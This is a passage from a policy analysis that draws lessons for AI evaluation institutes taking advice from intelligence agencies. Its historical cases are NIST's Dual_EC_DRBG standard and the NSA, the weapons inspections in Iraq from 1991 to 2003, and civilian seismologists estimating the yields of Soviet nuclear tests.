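Felten mainly criticised NIST for deferring to the NSA instead of using its own judgement. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and its overstretched staff had concentrated on the generators they understood. They told the reviewers that they had considered whether the generator contained a trapdoor, but should have considered whether to standardise a generator that could contain one. In the talk *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer who had worked on the standard, also blames an insular group of editors who ignored or played down comments from outsiders.

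The experts had only about two months for the review, and they could not read NIST's correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had cleared it. The NSA sent nobody to their main meeting. Most of the reviewers who addressed the question believed that NIST had acted in good faith, but Preneel said he had too little information to rule out that NIST was complicit.

A shortage of experts explains only part of the failure, because outsiders had found the problem and told NIST about it. An official with no knowledge of elliptic curves could have refused to standardise constants that nobody would explain. Lipner recommended making such refusals a general rule. Felten notes that NIST could also easily have generated new constants in public, by a method that let nobody choose them.

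The visiting committee concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. In its reply, NIST (2015) reported that it had put an extra $6 million into cryptography and related work and would hire more specialists. It was also revising its agreement with the NSA. It promised to publish comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade this, and to let people appeal if it broke its own procedures. Future standards would list NSA co-authors by name, whereas the random number standard had mentioned them only in its acknowledgements.

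NIST completed its new procedures in March 2016 as part of an effort to regain trust, according to Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016). Kelsey had already warned that such changes were mostly "not enough" to prevent a repeat. He thought NIST also needed its own expertise, a different culture, and an awareness that well-funded attackers might join a standards committee to weaken its work.

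NIST had a better method available, the open international competition it held to replace DES. Cryptographers published their designs and tried to break each other's. Rivest calls the winner, the Advanced Encryption Standard, perhaps the jewel of NIST's collection. Such competitions are too slow and expensive to hold for every standard, but they let NIST use the knowledge of outside experts without having to accept their claims on trust.

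### Advice that the receiver cannot check

NIST had some grounds for trusting the NSA. The DES tables had turned out to be sound. In the 1990s the NSA had also corrected a method it had designed for computing digital fingerprints of files. It never published its reasons, but the correction made the method stronger. An official reviewing this record in 2005 might reasonably have expected the NSA's next unexplained advice to be good as well.

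The NSA's good record as an adviser meant less because the agency could choose when to give bad advice. An agency that wanted to insert a weakness would put it where NIST was least able to notice, which was in elliptic curves. NIST's staff could judge the other generators competently, but getting sound advice on those gave them very little reason to trust the NSA's advice on Dual_EC_DRBG, the elliptic-curve generator.

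Some of the NSA's advice is still impossible to judge. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends 15 elliptic curves that the NSA generated from starting numbers it chose. A fixed formula turns each number into a curve, so the agency could not pick a curve directly, but it could have tried many numbers. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency would have needed about a million attempts to find one. There is no evidence that it did this, and Preneel reports that most experts believe the curves are safe. NIST cannot prove that they are, because it let the NSA choose the starting numbers.

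CAISI could easily be in the same position. Suppose the NSA, which now also writes the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, tells CAISI that one of its tests covers an unimportant skill and can be dropped. The advice might be sound and save months of work, but it might also protect a technique that the NSA uses against foreign networks and does not want anyone to study. CAISI could not tell the difference unless it could investigate the skill on its own.

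NIST published DES and Dual_EC_DRBG in full, and both stayed in use for years, so outsiders were eventually able to correct the public's view of DES and expose the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG. But an AI institute keeps many of its test questions private, and developers replace their models within months. If bad advice spoiled a test, the tested model would probably be obsolete before anyone found out.

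Lipner's rule against unexplained components is also harder to apply to AI. A good cipher needs no secret except the key, so NIST could insist on an explanation for everything else. A test for weapons risk may depend on facts that a defence scientist is not allowed to explain, and an institute that refused all unexplained advice would have a worse test.

The institute can still ask what the adviser would gain from misleading it. The NSA benefits from weak encryption and unpatched software flaws. It is much harder to see what Dstl or NNSA would gain from hiding a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent or a nuclear bomb, although either could make an honest mistake. The danger of self-interested advice is therefore greatest in cyber testing.

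## Weapons inspectors in Iraq: working from other states' intelligence

The civilian inspectors who searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons between 1991 and 2003 relied on intelligence agencies, as NIST did when it accepted a standard from the NSA that it could not judge. But the inspectors could often check a claim by going to the building and looking inside. In 1991 the agencies helped them uncover a secret nuclear weapons programme. Later in the decade, American intelligence reportedly used the inspections as cover for its own spying. In 2003 the inspectors' assessment of Iraq's weapons was more accurate than the agencies'.

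### What everyone missed before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Iraq had accepted these checks by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the time, governments declared their nuclear material and the IAEA verified the declarations. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year. The buildings they checked covered little more than a quarter of the site. In other parts of the site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the atoms a bomb needs.

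The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection of other buildings, but it had never done so in any country. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, who both later served as inspectors in Iraq, found no record of any government asking for a special inspection there or offering grounds for one. They add that the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies and would probably have rejected a tip.

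Intelligence agencies were unlikely to tip off the inspectors about Iraq's main enrichment method, because they had overlooked it too. Iraq was building calutrons, which use a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The heavier atoms swing wider than the lighter ones, so the machine can collect them separately. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then abandoned them for another process. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and added modern computer controls. Intelligence analysts, the IAEA and independent specialists had all failed to consider that a country might still choose this method. A security clearance would not have corrected that mistake, because the technical facts were already public and the error was in assumptions about which methods a country might use.

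### How the Action Team found the programme

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare its weapons programmes and give them up. The IAEA, headed by Hans Blix, was responsible for the nuclear programme. Blix set up an Action Team for Iraq, made up of a leader, three senior professionals and two clerks. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and was headed by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus.

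Such a small team had to borrow most of its expertise. The IAEA's own inspectors knew how to measure reactor fuel, but few had any reason to know what a bomb workshop looked like. The five recognised nuclear powers therefore nominated specialists in weapons design and enrichment. The first inspection team of 35 members flew to Baghdad in May.

Governments gave the Action Team what Thorne calls "sanitized" versions of their intelligence, presumably edited to protect the sources. According to Davis and Kay, agents' reports and overhead photographs were used to draw up a list of places to inspect, with the reasons for each. The leaders of the IAEA and UNSCOM decided which missions were worthwhile and chose people with the right skills. They revised the list after each visit.

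During the Gulf War, analysts had suspected that Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was a missile factory or a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. The inspectors found that it was neither. Iraq said the site made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it could draw far more electricity than that required. They photographed the buildings, and experts who had worked on the American calutrons of the Second World War studied the pictures.

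An Iraqi who said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project fled the country. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first inspection team had left. The discs could have been parts of calutron magnets, but nobody could be sure from the photographs, and defectors sometimes invent stories.

A second team went to look, but on 23 June guards kept it out of a military site. When the inspectors got in three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another base without notice. Guards stopped them there too, but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed its load. Iraqi security men shot at them and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film.

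The photographs were evidence that the Security Council could discuss openly without exposing an informant. On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Davis and Kay estimate that Tarmiya, if it had worked as designed, could have produced enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. In September another tip led inspectors to two buildings in central Baghdad. They seized a progress report on nuclear weapon design there, and Iraqi officials held them in the car park for days to try to get the papers back.

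Biological weapons were much harder to trace. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the later war, that nuclear programmes had been the easiest to investigate, because an inspector who finds one stage knows to look for the next. Biological programmes were probably the hardest. Iraq denied having one, and UNSCOM's inspectors had suspicions but no proof until 1995. That August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former supervisor of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Blix explained in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that even Kamel's papers did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon. They mainly showed how much Iraq had lied about its past.

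The intelligence improved as the agencies came to trust the inspectors. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that governments became more supportive after they saw that his colleagues were technically strong and could keep secrets. By 1997 the IAEA had what he calls a "coherent picture" of the nuclear programme, in which all the credible sources agreed. An AI institute may similarly have to show that it can handle a few secrets before agencies share useful intelligence with it.

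### How spying discredited UNSCOM

UNSCOM worked more closely with intelligence services than the IAEA did. Governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying them, so it had the problem of divided loyalty that UK AISI could have with its secondees. Its teams went to an American base in Bahrain for briefings before each mission and debriefings afterwards. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that some inspectors came from intelligence services and did both jobs at once, though he did not know how often.

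By 1996 UNSCOM wanted to find out how Iraq was hiding things from it. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors used commercial scanners to record the coded radio messages of Saddam's security forces, then took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The forces that hid documents also protected Saddam, so the recordings were valuable to a government that wanted to overthrow him. UNSCOM had no control over how the analysts used them.

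In early January 1999 the Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime (Gellman, 1999). *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that US officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspections.

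A second article, in March, was more damaging. UNSCOM monitored Iraqi factories and laboratories with video cameras, and since 1996 it had sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Citing unnamed American sources, Gellman (1999) reported that the technicians who built the relays were US intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. These were very useful to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. The US had not asked UNSCOM's leaders. US officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control and thought discovery unlikely.

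An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed some of the transmissions anyway and reported them to Tehran. GCHQ, the NSA's closest ally, intercepted his message and asked the NSA what was going on, but the NSA did not explain.

Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted that the antennas existed, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and would have found them. He said he had always opposed such spying, and in 1991 he had stopped American team leaders from reporting directly to Washington. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, publicly denying that UNSCOM had facilitated spying ("Absolutely not"), but according to Gellman, Butler said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had led much of the search for Iraq's hiding places, had already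 resigned in August 1998, accusing Washington of holding the inspections back. He later wrote that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping for its own purposes.

The White House maintained that everything it did had supported UNSCOM's search for weapons, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and it could now quote American sources. Iraq had barred the inspectors since December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed the country, and the affair made it very difficult to send UNSCOM back. It also gave any government that disliked UNSCOM's findings about weapons a respectable reason to ignore them, even though the findings were no less accurate.

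AI companies let civilian institutes test their unreleased models, and they might withdraw that access if an intelligence agency secretly used it for its own operations.

### Intelligence that flows one way

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and Blix became its head. The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC made most inspectors UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts on loan from a government could join only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

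Governments gave intelligence either to Blix or to a single office. The head of that office judged how useful it was and shared sensitive material only with Blix and the people he named. Under the plan, "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only," although UNMOVIC could talk to a provider to clarify a tip or explain what it needed.

In practice, a little information did flow back to the agencies that supplied intelligence. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had probably let them know whether it found anything at the sites they named. He considered that reasonable, and the system probably could not have worked otherwise, because an agency that never learns what happened to its tips cannot tell a good informant from a bad one. This feedback also gave agencies far less information than UNSCOM's recordings had.

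Making the inspectors more independent had drawbacks. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, taking their experience with them. The US Department of Defense's *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC*, an undated briefing paper, predicts that reduced American, British and European influence would make the new commission more acceptable internationally but less effective. It also warns that the smaller American presence might discourage Washington from sharing sensitive intelligence. Blix did receive little at first, but the supply improved after November 2002, when the Security Council strengthened the inspectors' rights. By January 2003 he was content with the number of sites he was receiving but complained that there was so little at them.

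### Following the tips, 2002 to 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion. UNMOVIC carried out more than 730 inspections at 411 sites (Aita, 2003, *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*). The IAEA carried out another 247 at 147 sites, according to a Newsweek count printed with Baute's article.

Blix said that UNMOVIC went to "a great many sites" suggested by intelligence agencies and found something at only three (Los Angeles Times, 2003). An account published by the IAEA lists the finds as a collection of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. None of them was a weapon of mass destruction. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain passed on intelligence about 19 sites, of which UNMOVIC visited seven, examined one in part and checked another with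 ground-penetrating radar.

AP's *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* reported in January 2003 that inspectors had visited 13 sites which American and British agencies considered major "facilities of concern", and had seen no sign of renewed weapons work at any of them. If half of such sites had been active, and inspectors had a 30% chance of detecting the work at each active site, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding nothing at all 13. If only one site in ten had been active, the chance would have been about 67%. The result was therefore decent evidence against a widespread revival but weak evidence against a small, well-hidden one. The result would be weaker evidence still if Iraq had hidden its work the same way at every site, such as by moving equipment on trucks.

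UNMOVIC made its most substantial discovery by checking Iraq's own declaration. Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2 missile, and a panel of experts concluded unanimously that it could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Inspectors then supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

The inspectors were less successful at working out what had happened to Iraq's old weapons. Using a method called material balance, they took the amount Iraq had made, subtracted what it had fired in its war with Iran and what it had destroyed, and asked about the remainder. Small errors in these figures can change the remainder a lot. In a hypothetical example, if Iraq had made 10,000 shells, fired 7,000 and destroyed 2,500, then 500 would be missing. But if the number fired could be wrong by 10% in either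 direction, the number missing could be anything from zero to 1,200.

Blix thought Iraq kept good records, so figures that did not add up made him suspicious. He later accepted that its bookkeeping had been poor in the rush at the end of the Gulf War. Saddam had ordered the destruction of his banned weapons in 1991, much of it without inspectors present. But even before the invasion, Blix warned the Security Council not to conclude that unaccounted-for items existed, and he refused to say whether the empty warheads were part of a larger hidden stock or old debris.

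### The Niger documents

The IAEA's best-known work that winter was a check of documents, which required no site visit. The American and British governments had claimed that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger, and in February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to record such a deal. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster.

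The forgeries were crude. One letter supposedly came from Niger's president, but its signature was "childlike" and clearly not his, sources told CNN (2003). Another was dated October 2000 but was on the paper of a 1980s military government and carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed.

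Anyone with the documents, some real letters for comparison and a list of Niger's ministers could have discovered this, and the IAEA had lacked only the documents. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after ElBaradei's statement, did not dispute his conclusion and noted that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over. Britain stood by its claim, saying that it had other intelligence, but the IAEA had never seen that intelligence and so could not test it.

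ElBaradei also told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Three days before the invasion, Vice-President Dick Cheney nevertheless claimed that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*.

### Why the inspectors came closer to the truth

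After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country without the obstacles the inspectors had faced. David Kay, its first leader, had led some of the 1991 inspections. In early 2004 he said, "We were all wrong." His successor, Charles Duelfer, had been the American deputy head of UNSCOM. The group's final report that autumn concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, although Saddam had hoped to resume work on weapons once sanctions ended.

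The IAEA had been right about nuclear weapons. UNMOVIC had been right in a more limited way, because it had declined to claim that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons. Blix thought Iraq might very well have some. He came close to telling the Security Council that Iraq still had anthrax, then went through the evidence again with his scientists and decided it was not strong enough. The civilian inspectors insisted on physical evidence or documents before asserting anything, though their instincts were no better than those of the intelligence analysts.

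The inspectors could also visit sites themselves. For almost four years after December 1998 there were no inspectors in Iraq, and intelligence agencies had to rely heavily on satellites, records of attempted purchases and defectors. Baute argues that inspectors on the ground could easily have settled many of the worries that arose in that period. He also thinks that having 137 member states protected the IAEA from the political pressure that a single government can put on its own analysts. While inspectors were out of Iraq, IAEA staff built up their databases. They had learned the value of this precaution after 1993, when so many people left that only the team's leader had any experience of the earlier inspections.

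Intelligence tips can be useful, and in 1991 they led inspectors to a real programme. By 2002 there was almost nothing left to find, so nearly every tip was bound to fail, however carefully the agencies had chosen it. The agencies' error was to remain so confident as the failures accumulated.

The inspectors were right, but their findings had little influence. The IAEA had set them out in detailed reports in the late 1990s. By 2002, many of the officials who had followed the subject had moved on, and Baute believes that policymakers listened more to alarming statements on television. He concludes that the agency should have publicised its work better. CAISI cannot publicise its work while it is under orders not to publish.

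AI institutes also have far weaker powers than the inspectors in Iraq, who could demand to see any site, document or person. There isn't always a building to visit, either. Inspectors can check a tip that a country is enriching uranium at Tarmiya by going there, whereas an institute told that a model could help with a nerve agent still has to design a test for it.

### The IAEA's rules today, and Iran

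The IAEA now uses intelligence that its directors would probably have refused before 1991. Under its statute, member states should provide any information they judge helpful. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement introduced in 1997 because of the agency's failure in Iraq, gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. If a tip raises a question about such a country, the agency must give the government a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion. Its analysts also compare the tip with the country's declarations, satellite images, published material and the agency's own samples.

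Iran has tested this system severely. From 2005 the IAEA studied documents from member states that described Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries. The suppliers would not let the IAEA give Iran copies of many of them, so Iran could also object that it had no proper way to answer the accusations. In an assessment published in November 2011, the IAEA judged the information as a whole to be credible. More than ten governments had contributed, and what they supplied was consistent with what the agency had learned for itself. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and that there were no credible signs of weapons work after 2009.

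A later tip was much easier to check. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there early the next year and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Other governments could accept that result without trusting Israel, because the IAEA had collected the samples itself.

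## Nuclear test monitoring: how civilian seismologists built their own expertise

The IAEA could check Israel's tip because its inspectors took their own samples. Scientists who monitor nuclear tests can get evidence more easily. A large underground explosion shakes the ground all over the world, and the government responsible cannot stop a university in another country from recording it. In the late 1950s hardly anyone outside government could tell such an explosion from an earthquake. By the 1980s civilian seismologists could estimate an explosion's size well enough to show that the US government was exaggerating the power of Soviet tests.

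### One explosion to go on

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and President Eisenhower insisted that scientists first agree on how to detect cheating. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer. Underground tests were the hardest problem. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the experts had seismic records of just one, an American test in Nevada called Rainier. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. They nevertheless agreed that a worldwide monitoring system was feasible.

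That October the United States got useful records from five more underground explosions. When the scientists met again in late 1959, they split along national lines over what the records meant. The Americans fitted one formula to the data and the Soviets another, where m is seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of how strongly the ground shakes, and Y is the yield in kilotons:

American: m = 3.65 + log Y

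Soviet: m = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion log Y is zero, so the American formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so monitors would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year under the American formula and about 3,000 under the Soviet one. The Soviets, who wanted to show that a ban was enforceable, had left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes. They also criticized the American seismograph, which every American present defended.

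The Americans had also brought a new theory, called decoupling, that setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, presented it together with Hans Bethe, who supported one. The theory was more credible because Bethe was arguing against his own political preference, but the Soviets dismissed it as speculation. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty they signed in 1963.

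With only six explosions to study, competent scientists could honestly reach the conclusions their governments preferred, and nobody outside the talks had the data to determine who was right.

### What the Pentagon paid for

In September 1959 the US Defense Department started VELA, a research programme to improve the detection of foreign nuclear tests. Its seismic branch was VELA Uniform. Spending on seismology before 1970 came to $202 million, unadjusted for inflation, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). A large share went to building and running seismic stations. Universities received around $6 million a year in the period before 1983.

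The most useful result was a network of standard seismic stations across most of the non-communist world, with about 115 at its peak in the early 1970s. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, a civilian agency, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, set it up. The agency's staff copied the recordings onto microfilm, and the National Academies found that American and foreign scientists used them more than recordings from any other research network. The recordings also helped geologists test the theory of plate tectonics.

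A seismologist could learn the methods by studying earthquakes and later apply them to explosions, without a security clearance or any prior interest in bombs. Universities trained students on seismic recordings, and a researcher who doubted a colleague's result could get the recordings on film and measure them again. The Air Force had its own monitoring network and kept the exact constants in its yield formula classified. Civilians didn't need those constants, because the United States had declassified the yields of enough of its own tests for them to work out a formula.

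### The same magnitude, two yields

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it, but both countries said they would observe it from 1976. The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which runs the military network, soon began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit.

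To estimate a yield, seismologists first average the magnitude that many stations calculate from P waves, the compression waves that arrive first. They then convert it with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these versions for explosions in hard or water-saturated rock at the main American and Soviet test sites:

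Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test measures magnitude 6.0. The Nevada constants give log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57, or a yield of about 370 kilotons, which is a clear violation. The Semipalatinsk constants give log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons, which is legal.

The constants vary a little between publications. The National Academies quote a pair from a Russian seismologist that gives about 300 and 103 kilotons for the same magnitude. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* uses magnitudes with extra station corrections, and its formula gives about 84 kilotons for the Soviet site. All three formulas for the Soviet site put a magnitude 6.0 test under the limit.

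The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs P waves. The colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of the signal through, so a Soviet explosion looks about half a magnitude larger than an American one of equal yield. Seismologists call this difference the bias.

There had been early signs of this bias. In 1960 Soviet delegates claimed that 660 tonnes of chemical explosive had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada would. Latter refused to believe them without supporting details. Khalturin and colleagues find the claim understandable now that the bias is known. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device the United States exploded on an Alaskan island in 1965.

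### Half a correction

In 1977, AFTAC's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but they recommended about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The official correction was 0.2. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) calculate a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and say that officials had evidence at the time for at least 0.4.

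The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached magnitude 6.2. Evernden and Marsh use a slightly different Nevada formula for large explosions, log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, and it shows how much depended on the correction:

| Subtracted from magnitude 6.2 | Calculated yield |
|---|---|
| nothing | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official correction | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's correction | about 173 kilotons |

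Evernden and Marsh put the five largest tests at between 155 and 195 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, and thought that local rock or small errors in the formula probably explained the excess. Van der Vink and Paine note that the results fell within the scatter expected if every test had been at or below 150 kilotons. The seismologists had therefore ruled out the huge violations that AFTAC's first estimates implied, though they could not exclude a test of 160 or 170 kilotons. The treaty tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

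From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also misused seismology's stated accuracy, which was a factor of two. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on testing, told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. It was just as likely to measure 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error being in its favour.

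Evernden, a geophysicist at the civilian US Geological Survey, was the first to demonstrate the bias, with John Filson, in the early 1970s. Lynn Sykes and Paul Richards of Columbia University also argued for a large correction. Their side had several independent kinds of evidence:

- Surface waves travel along the ground and largely escape the hot rock below. For 33 Soviet tests, P waves with the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times larger than surface waves did. A correction of about 0.45 removed the disagreement at Semipalatinsk.
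- Rock that absorbs P waves also slows them down. Soviet bulletins had published arrival times at Semipalatinsk for decades, and Evernden used them to get 0.45 again.
- A journalist had quoted CIA estimates that new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Sykes pointed out that the tests from before 1976 matched those yields only with a large correction.

The last argument used intelligence that had reached the press. People with clearances also agreed with the civilians. Internal papers at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, reported no evidence of Soviet cheating, and the laboratory's director repeated this to Congress in 1985. Some of the evidence for the bias came from studies that the Defense Department had carried out and cleared for publication. The dispute was more between most of the specialists and the officials who used their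 numbers than between open and secret science.

Van der Vink and Paine think some of those officials wanted the argument to drag on because it delayed a complete test ban. Both writers had a stake in the matter. Van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that runs seismic stations, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that was setting up its own stations. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that people in government who hoped to slow a ban regarded the limitations of their preferred measuring method as "virtues".

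### The Joint Verification Experiment

To measure the yield of a nuclear test with CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The Reagan administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. CORRTEX needs careful preparation, since a one-metre error in the distance between cable and bomb can change the estimate by 50 kilotons. It cannot detect a secret test because someone has to drill the hole before the explosion.

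In May 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the report flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, according to figures in the Washington Post, while Soviet seismologists measuring from far away got 140. By the CORRTEX reading, the United States had broken the treaty. American officials replied that the true yield was below the limit and that a reading 10% too high was well within CORRTEX's margin of error, though they had made less allowance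 for error when judging Soviet tests.

The Soviet government had also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. Outsiders could have used them to check the disputed formula, but the US government refused to release them, even though Moscow had apparently agreed to publication. In 1989 Soviet scientists settled the matter by publishing yields in a Russian journal. Seismologists in Norway had recorded four of the more recent explosions, and their measurements matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

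The match rests on only four points, and it would look equally good if the Soviets had understated every yield by the same proportion. The study of Azgir and Shagan River is less vulnerable to that error. Its formula drew on explosions of announced yield from various parts of the world, adjusted for local rock, and adding the Soviet figures hardly changed it. According to *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights* (2008), Richards later compared the monitors' estimates with official Soviet yields and concluded that seismologists could now do "a very good job indeed".

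Meanwhile, civilians had gained access to Soviet territory. In 1986 the NRDC agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary stations around the Semipalatinsk site. The next year members of Congress proposed a dozen more, to be run by the Geological Survey. The White House rejected the proposal, although it also complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. IRIS and the Geological Survey still began a joint programme with the Academy in 1988.

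In February 1990 the Bush administration's report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely". The two governments agreed on new verification rules, including measurements for tests above 50 kilotons, according to a review in Berfrois of Sykes's memoir. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The scientific case had been strong since 1977, so better evidence can't fully explain the change. The Cold War was ending, and the accusation had lost much of its political use.

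### What the international system can see

A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) already operates a monitoring system. Kalau (2026), in *More than 300 seismic, underwater and atmospheric listening stations*, claims that the system has never missed a confirmed test. A test that it missed would probably never be confirmed, so this record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The CTBTO shares its data and analysis with member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

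The system recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, from about magnitude 4.1 for the first to 6.1 for the last. Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, and radioactive gas shows that it was nuclear. The stations detected xenon consistent with the 2006 and 2013 tests, but none after the 2009 test. The old calibration problem returned because North Korea has published no measured yields that outsiders can check. At magnitude 6.1, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 160 kilotons and the Nevada formula about 490.

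Smaller explosions are harder to interpret. Ringdal (1989) warned that no seismic method could reliably tell a small underground nuclear explosion from a chemical one of similar size. In the early 1990s, some experts feared that ordinary mine blasts would overwhelm monitoring systems. Khalturin and colleagues found that the number of detectable blasts was about a hundredth of the number predicted, partly because mines usually fire their charges in sequence instead of all at once.

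A dispute in February 2026 shows the limits of the public monitoring system. Christopher Yeaw, a senior US State Department official, said China had secretly tested a nuclear device in June 2020. His evidence included a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from the Chinese test site, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. China denied the claim. The CTBTO confirmed that its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from that data alone. Its system can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and both events were far smaller.

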